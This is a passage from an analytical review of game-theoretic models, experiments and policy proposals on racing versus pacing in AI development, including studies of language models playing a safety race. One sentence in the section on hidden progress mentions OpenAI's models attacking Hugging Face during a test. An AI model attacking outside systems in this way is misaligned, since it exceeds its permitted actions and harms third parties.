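In a single prisoner's dilemma, a developer rushes its release whether or not it can see how its rival tests. When the game repeats, a developer's only incentive to test is how its rival will respond, so the rival must be able to find out whether it tested. Customers don't need to know, which could make restraint easier, because a rival has experts who can probe a new model and may hire people who worked on it.

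But a rival usually sees only the product and what its maker publishes. A short gap between two releases may mean that a company skipped tests or that it ran them faster. If rivals could respond only to serious failures, the threat of retaliation would be weak, as it was when customers could judge developers only by their failures. Suppose that, in the worked example, the first serious failure by either developer leads both to hurry from then on. With δ at 0.9, hurrying once gains a developer 15 and adds only about 6 to its expected losses from retaliation. The threat would work only if δ were at least about 0.98. A rival that learned directly about skipped tests, and never raised a false alarm, would need to notice them only 14% of the time.

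### Developers that copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, preprint 2019, journal version 2020) models a race of many rounds in which developers copy strategies that have worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Two developers at a time race through W rounds. In each round they share revenue b in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c in each round. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Others may also discover in any round that it is working unsafely, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

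The simulated population has 100 developers. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Developers tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more, and occasionally try a random strategy.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, which gives each half of B/W per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. So when p is above 1 − 1/s, both developers do better if both are safe. However, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. In a population split evenly between the two types, safe developers earn more, and safety therefore spreads, only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

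If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe development spreads although the developers would earn more if all were safe. Counting only the prize, the paper's formulas give these payoffs in units of B/W:

| Risk of a setback (p) | T, R, P, S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe development |
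| 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| 0.7 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.23, 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe development |
| 0.9 | 0.15, 0.5, 0.08, 0 | Stag hunt | Safe development |

Han and colleagues call the three regions the innovation zone, the dilemma zone and the compliance zone. They argue that regulators should restrain unsafe work only in the dilemma zone, since developers already do what is best for the group in the other two. But the paper counts only developers as the group and measures social welfare by their average earnings, so it leaves out harm to the public. Below 0.33, where the developers are in deadlock, people outside the industry may still have good reason to want them to slow down.

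The thresholds look very high for a product release, but they depend on how much time unsafe work saves. A company that saves two or three weeks on a year's work gains about 5% in speed (s = 1.05), and the dilemma zone then runs from a risk of about 5% to 68%. The dilemma zone also grows with the number of competitors. When many developers race, the compliance zone disappears, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

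#### Short and long races

Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. A developer that starts safely and then copies its opponent falls behind an unsafe one in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize. Being found out barely matters to an unsafe developer either, because it costs only one round's revenue and almost all the money is in the prize.

In a long race, the revenue from each round matters more than the prize for winning. In the paper's example, the race lasts a million rounds and the prize is 10,000. The developers share revenue of 4 in each round, and working safely costs a developer 1. Suppose unsafe work is found out half the time. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 1.5 × (1 − p) each, where p is the level of risk. In an evenly split population, a safe developer averages 1.4, because it takes all the revenue whenever it meets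 an unsafe one that has been found out. An unsafe developer averages 1.35 × (1 − p), so safety spreads at any level of risk. When the risk is below one third, the developers would earn more if all were unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage speed. This conclusion is open to the same objection, that it doesn't count harm to the public.

A company that expects to sell models for decades is in a situation like the long race, where monitoring works. If its leaders come to believe the first company to build AGI will take the whole market within a few years, the same monitoring may no longer deter them. The model can't be used to determine which belief is right, and nobody has measured p or s for real developers.

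#### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

The follow-up paper *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives safe developers ways to respond besides becoming unsafe themselves. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Both measures also slow down the developer that takes them.

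In the dilemma zone, sanctions usually reduce unsafe work more than rewards do, and even inefficient sanctions can help. If each sanction stops both developers completely, the punishing strategy has the advantage over the unsafe one throughout the zone. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient by much more. But unlike rewards, strong sanctions that barely slow the punisher also suppress unsafe work in the innovation zone, where developers as a group earn more from it. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high.

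*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) looks for a rule that works when the risk is unknown. Before each race, two developers can promise each other to work safely. If one breaks the promise, the other developer or an institution sanctions it, while a developer that never promised can work unsafely without penalty. Refusing to promise still has a disadvantage, because developers that make such promises work unsafely when they race against one that refuses.

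With these pledges, most developers openly refuse to commit when the risk is low, and most behave safely when it is higher. When sanctions are weak relative to their cost, some developers promise to be safe and then cheat. The institution must also be able to tell a broken promise from a kept one, so the pledge doesn't remove the problem of hidden testing.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. In networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few, unsafe work becomes much less common, and there is less need for regulation. Arranging developers in a grid, where all have the same number of rivals, changes little. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry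 through a small number of well-connected firms. This may be useful where thousands of companies build AI products. It may not apply to the most capable models, because only a handful of companies make them and the populations in the study have 100 or more members.

### Racing or pacing as the safety threshold rises

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) ties the risk of disaster to how far capabilities have outrun safety research, whereas in Han's models the chance of a setback doesn't depend on that gap. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the two firms share a risk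 of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. If both firms pace, advancing only as fast as the threshold, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) compared with racing, where g is the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit at the full rate. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, rising risk. The possible outcomes change when the effective hazard crosses either amount.

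With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

One of the paper's examples has an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate r of 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. But suppose one firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the firm does. The leader gets 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

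When pacing succeeds, a leader near the threshold slows or pauses until its rival catches up, and then both advance with the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also show that a grim trigger can sustain pacing when the firms start level, if the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary and both firms prefer pacing to racing. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms keep racing, because pausing would reduce their growth while leaving them exposed to the danger they had already created. Firms may therefore find it easier to start pacing early.

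A hazard of 0.9 is extremely high. It means a 59% chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The boundaries are so high because profits in the example grow very fast, by a factor of 2.7 over that time if both firms race. If racing raised both firms' profits by only about 10% a year, and g were still one half, a hazard of 5% a year would be enough to make pacing possible. The firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the harm to society.

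Faster progress on safety favours pacing, since firms then give up less growth by waiting for it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same profit rates, racing is the only equilibrium when g is below 0.1, and pacing is the only one when g is above 0.55. But research that made exceeding the threshold less dangerous could move firms back towards racing, much as safer technology could increase the danger in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

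#### How hidden progress undermines pacing

Companies have AI systems inside their laboratories that the public hasn't seen. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival only after a deployment lag L. A firm that races secretly can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival knows. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap.

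With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula makes secret racing worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L),

compared with 0.4 for pacing. Pacing can therefore last only if L is at most about 0.61. With a hazard of 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.20. If the unit of time were a year, those limits would be about seven months and ten weeks. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can last however long the lag is, and below 0.5 no lag is short enough.

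This result conflicts with some findings from models of a single race, where teams that know each other's capabilities can be more dangerous than teams that don't. Knowing a rival's position can tempt a developer to overtake it, but developers need that knowledge to respond to a broken promise. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking progress inside a company. The evaluators would have to share their findings with rivals, or at least warn them.

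The extension leaves out dangers that arise before deployment, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during a test. Also, neither firm in the model can speed up safety research, because the threshold rises by itself. A pause would be worth more to the firms if they could use it to make their own models safer.

### What the proposals for coordinated pacing ask

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fudenberg and Koh give a later count of 1,386 signatories. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers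 urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague.

The signatories say that intense competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this the classic prisoner's dilemma, but the statement fits a stag hunt equally well. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If that is true, Anthropic is in a stag hunt, or in a repeated game where it fears retaliation, rather than in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and verification could be enough to change what it does.

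Amodei went further than the letter in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, advocating slower capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called for coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop certain training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause include the participation of several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country, agreed rules on what starts and ends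 the pause, and somebody to settle disputes. Each laboratory would also have to verify that the others had stopped.

Rivals can easily verify that a company has not released a model, but not whether it is still training one, how it uses its models internally, or how thoroughly it tests them. An agreement that covered only releases would be the simplest to check, but it could make secret racing more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer wait before deployment gives a cheating firm more time to build a lead. To check an agreement on thorough testing, rivals would need to know which tests a company had finished before release, and the company itself writes most of what they can read about its testing.

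A pact among American companies would also leave out developers in other countries. Axios reports that laboratories and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are catching up. Two companies gain less from restraint if a third can take their customers, and retaliating against each other does not deter the third.

### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

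Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, whatever the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors not to develop or release products.

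Felstead shows how the legal risk varies with the design of the pause. He starts from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers then pause similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause could be automatically illegal. An arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

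Commitments, notices, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that the companies had an agreement. The grim trigger needs no contract, since each developer can decide alone how to respond to the other. But it works poorly when a developer takes a long time to find out that its rival has rushed, and setting up a system to find out sooner may expose the companies to legal risk.

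A court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to a sale. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by individual states even if federal officials approved of the pause.

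Companies can cooperate on safety without limiting output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, and argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation. A proposal in Lawfare would have the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a statute.

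### The objection that pacing protects incumbents

The legal concern is well founded. Economists explain price-fixing cartels with the same calculation that leads companies to keep testing thoroughly in the repeated game. Firms keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them, and a cartel lasts longer when its members can quickly detect cheating. A system that let AI companies monitor one another's development plans could help them test more, or help them delay improvements that customers want.

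A related worry is that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings of this from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published before Amodei's September essay, makes this case against his earlier proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compares such rules to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generics never reach the market.

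The companies' support for pacing is weak evidence about their motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, both firms earn more by pacing than by racing because they avoid a disaster, so even a purely selfish firm would want a rule that made its rival slow down. It would also welcome a rule that kept out new competitors, although the model has no new entrants. The details of the rules that companies support are better evidence. In the model's pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead and the follower is free to catch up. A rule that limited only the most advanced AI models would resemble this, whereas one that imposed the same fixed costs on every developer would burden small companies most and could preserve the leaders' advantage.

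## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

The models described so far assume that developers work out their best strategy or copy the most successful developer. Experiments can show what players actually do under similar incentives, because the researcher sets the payoffs and records every move. Economists have studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the lab for decades, and researchers have now had people and language models play the race.

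### A race for a £2 prize

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment with people and reported it in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it took nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split them.

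Playing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. After each round, each player saw the other's moves, earnings, risk and progress.

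Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. More than half of the participants came from South Africa or Poland.

#### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict how often they played Unsafe.

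Neither prediction held. Participants played Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they played. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who played Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than any other group, and the difference from each of the others is barely statistically significant. But more than two thirds of this group were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

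If company leaders responded to risk as these participants did, increasing a developer's own losses from failure might do less to discourage rushing than the two-developer model suggests. However, the participants played only one short race, so they had little chance to learn how damaging the higher risk was.

#### Following a rival and falling behind

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest pattern is that participants tended to copy their rival's previous move. In the fullest regression, an Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a participant who had just played Safe, this multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

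Some of this may not be imitation, because some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of Unsafe play in their preregistered analysis, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker, although it gave the paper its title. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the participant's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant. Adding up the coefficients for the other situations gives a smaller effect or the opposite one:

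| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Participants fell behind when they chose Safe and their rival chose Unsafe. Immediately after such a round, the size of the gap made little difference to their next choice, so they seem to have reacted more to the rival's last move than to how far behind they were. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and do not prove that one move caused the next. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have played Unsafe without competition.

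### Which game the participants were playing

As Fernández Domingos and Han point out, a single round of this race is a deadlock. Over a whole race, however, the risk of a setback can change which game the players face. Suppose each player either always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe, and let p be the maximum risk. Two Safe players expect 59 points each, and two Unsafe players expect 68(1 − p) each, the totals given earlier. If only one plays Unsafe, that player expects 121.6(1 − p), and the Safe player gets 5.4.

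| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race is a deadlock when p is below about 0.13, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 0.52, and a stag hunt up to about 0.92. Above that, always playing Safe is dominant. The paper derives the same three thresholds. It calls the race a social dilemma whenever two Safe players do better than two Unsafe ones, a definition that also covers the stag hunts at 60% and 90% risk. None of the three groups played at a risk that makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

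This classification makes the failed prediction more surprising. At a maximum risk of 60%, always playing Safe is the better choice only for someone who is at least 68% sure that the rival will do the same. At 90%, being 3% sure is enough. In the paper's evolutionary model, Unsafe play also falls sharply towards zero once the maximum risk passes 60%. Yet participants in the two groups played Unsafe equally often.

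The participants could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which changes the game again. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback and yields an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium once players can also start with either move and then copy the rival. At a maximum risk of 60%, the only equilibrium outcome is for both to play Unsafe throughout and expect 27 points each, although both would get 59 by playing Safe. With these richer strategies available, the 60% race does have the central feature of a prisoner's dilemma. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and then copy each other.

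Two features of the race limit what we can learn from it about AI releases. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, which corresponds to M = 0 in the two-developer model. The loser also faced no risk, however often it had played Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player could keep about 17 points by staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival, but could expect only 7 from tying with it. A developer that releases second still faces risk because its model can fail.

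### What laboratory dilemmas show about restraint

In a typical experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two people see each other's moves after every round, and the game then has a fixed chance of ending. People cooperate more in these games than in a single round, and more as the chance of another round rises, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017). The theory of retaliation predicts this.

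But people may not cooperate even when the future matters enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. In 2018, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled data from many experiments and concluded that cooperation becomes common only when it is a good choice even for someone quite unsure whether the other player will cooperate. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) estimates this relationship from 996 of those participants, who played 18 versions of the game.

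In the repeated version of the two-developer model, a developer had to be at least 14% sure that its rival would show restraint before doing so itself when δ was 0.9, and at least 83% sure when δ was 0.6. Restraint is an equilibrium at both values, but the experiments suggest that it would be much more common at 0.9.

The payoff from cooperating alone matters for the same reason. It doesn't affect the minimum δ, but in the experiments in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), changing it affected cooperation whether or not the players could communicate. Suppose that more customers in the worked example waited for the thorough developer, so that it earned 25 instead of 15 when its rival hurried. With δ at 0.6, it would then need to be only 63% sure that its rival would cooperate, down from 83%. This supports the advice from Askell and colleagues to reduce what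 a company loses by cooperating alone.

More competitors make restraint harder to start. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* treats cooperation between two players as lasting only if both cooperate in the first round. If each has a 70% chance of doing so, both do 49% of the time. By the same reasoning, six developers would all start with restraint 12% of the time.

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) notes that the data Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled come from games in which players see every move correctly. Developers cannot see each other's tests, so an experiment that Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Fréchette published in 2019 is closer to their situation. In one condition, participants saw each other's moves correctly. In the other two, they received unreliable signals of those moves, which were either shown to both players or private to each.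 Participants sustained cooperation in all three conditions. When the signals were unreliable, they were more lenient and did not always retaliate at the first sign of defection.

Leniency could help developers keep testing when a rival's model fails through bad luck. The grim trigger makes no allowance for bad luck, which is one reason it worked so poorly when developers could respond only to failures. But a lenient player is easier to exploit. The participants got some information after every round, whereas a developer may learn nothing about its rival's testing for several releases.

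### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with seven language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared its moves in the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

The models differed far more from one another than from any general human pattern. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Over whole races, five of the models responded to the maximum risk as follows (the figures for people leave out the first round):

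| Player | Unsafe play at 10% risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to risk. It almost always played Unsafe at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. This is roughly the best play given the payoffs for fixed strategies, since the race is a deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at 90%, where playing Safe requires very little trust.

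Players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its records. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its records fitted none of the eleven patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely helped predict what either OpenAI model did.

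The models' choices also depended heavily on instructions. When Pham and colleagues told a model to play an executive who was very willing to take risks rather than one who was very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk had made almost no difference to their choices.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the race. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore appear to follow a strategy without being able to calculate its expected payoff.

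#### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with more than two players, using only the two OpenAI models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, well above its rate with two players. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players.

These races cannot isolate the effect of competition, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. The companies share 4 points of revenue each round, and safety costs each company 1 point. If all play Safe, each company makes a profit of 1 point per round with two players and 0.33 with three, but loses 0.2 with five. With five players, a company would have a reason to cut safety even if it expected every rival to be careful, because its share of the revenue would not cover the cost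 of safety.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. That resembles the finding about people who fall behind, but the researchers did not assign positions at random. An Unsafe move helps put a player in the lead, so its position partly reflects its earlier choices. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost equally often whatever its position.

### Language models as advisers

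*GT-HarmBench* tests what language models recommend to others in a single decision. Its developers matched each risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository to one or more of six games and turned the matches into stories. The basic stories describe the outcome of each combination of choices without numbers.

The benchmark appeared in February 2026 with 2,009 stories, and a later revision has 1,535. Each of 15 models advises both sides, and the pair of answers counts as a success only if both maximise the total payoff. In the revised version, the models succeeded in 61% of all stories and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Those dilemmas cover subjects as different as autonomous weapons and commercial competition, so the 47% does not measure how often models would recommend finishing the tests before a release.

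The models also differed widely from one another. In the February version, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended cooperation to both sides in 93% of prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59%, Gemini 3 Pro in 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. GPT-5.2 did so in only 25% of stag hunts, where cooperation should be easier because it is an equilibrium. The details of the stories seem to have influenced some models at least as much as the order of the payoffs.

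Adding numerical payoffs to the story reduced the share of socially best choices in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. With only the payoffs and no story, the models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A low defection rate in a realistic story may therefore reflect moral cues in the text rather than a stable preference for cooperation.

The researchers also added arrangements to the stories that might help the two sides cooperate. Across all the games, adding a trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side raised the success rate by 31 percentage points, while adding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, reassurance made matters worse, as the game's payoffs would lead one to expect. When told that the other side would give way, models often advised pressing ahead, and the share of mutual disasters rose from 6% to 38%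 with contracts and to 26% with messages.

### What these players can show about companies

An experiment can show how players respond to given payoffs, but not whether real developers face them. The experimenters decided how much a lead was worth and how dangerous Unsafe play was, and the race included no buyers. Even if every participant had played Unsafe, the result would not show how many customers a developer gains by releasing a few weeks early.

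Most laboratory studies use students, and the race experiment recruited people online to play for a few pounds. A company has far more at stake, more time to decide, and staff who can calculate the consequences, so it may come closer than these participants to the choice that maximises its profit. It also has directors, lawyers and employees who may object to a rushed release. These differences make the percentages a poor guide to how often companies cut their tests short.

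The tendency to follow a rival is more likely to carry over to developers, because it appears both in the race and in many experiments on repeated dilemmas. But the participants saw whether their rival had played Safe or Unsafe. A developer that sees only a rival's early release may cut its own tests even if the rival released early because it worked faster.

Language models are a worse substitute for companies than people are, because describing the same choice differently can change what the models do. Their answers matter directly only if companies ask them for advice. A manager who wanted to release early could then get a more favourable recommendation from some models by adding payoff figures to the description.

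## Experiments and surveys on what buyers can tell about a model's safety

The race experiments did not include customers, but the temptation to rush a release depends partly on what customers notice. In the two-developer model, rushing was no longer advantageous once buyers could tell more than half the time which developer had been thorough. Evidence on what buyers can tell comes from an experiment with a simulated market and from the ratings that buyers can consult. Both rest on the assumption that someone knows how good a model is, but often nobody knows how well aligned it is.

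### An experimental market for good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small version of Akerlof's market. They recruited 330 people online, and each person made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Participants earned about 10 pence (30 "coins") for a correct answer and learned after every round whether the answer was right.

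A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The researchers replaced all ten after every round but kept the share of bad ones the same, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

The groups also differed in what they could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. A benchmark group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems in ten, also saw the quality of each system's training data and could identify the good system with certainty. The other six groups had 50 people each.

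The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The design implies these chances that a delegated decision would be right, if participants who saw scores avoided the low ones:

| Bad systems in ten | Names only | Accuracy score | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Participants who saw only names should therefore have delegated when three systems were bad and relied on themselves otherwise. But their estimates of how many systems were bad did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the number when it was three and underestimated it when it was six or nine. They delegated less when more systems were bad, but the adjustment was much too small.

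The accuracy score changed which systems people chose, but not how often they delegated. It cut the odds of picking a bad system by about 91% when three were bad, 60% when six were, and 55% when nine were. Over ten decisions, participants with the score earned 36 more coins than those without it when three systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. That is about one extra correct answer in ten. The score almost entirely offset an increase in bad systems from three to six. With nine bad systems, the gain was only 8 coins and not statistically significant.

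The oddest result came from the benchmark group, whose members could see which system was right 90% of the time but delegated only 58% of their decisions. They lost an average of 147 coins, or 18% of what they could have expected from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as explanations, but did not measure which was responsible.

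The participants were reluctant to use AI at all, which is different from being reluctant to change suppliers. When they did delegate, they almost always chose the good system. Their reluctance is therefore weak evidence that proving a model's quality brings in fewer customers than it should. If customers could see alignment this clearly, many might move to the more careful developer.

#### How far the result applies to alignment

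In this experiment, quality meant accuracy and data quality, and the paper explicitly excludes alignment. The accuracy score was reported truthfully, and participants knew how often it was misleading. Real buyers rarely know how often a model with good test results turns out to be bad. The researchers think that if quality had meant safety or fairness, people might have underestimated the risks even with full disclosure.

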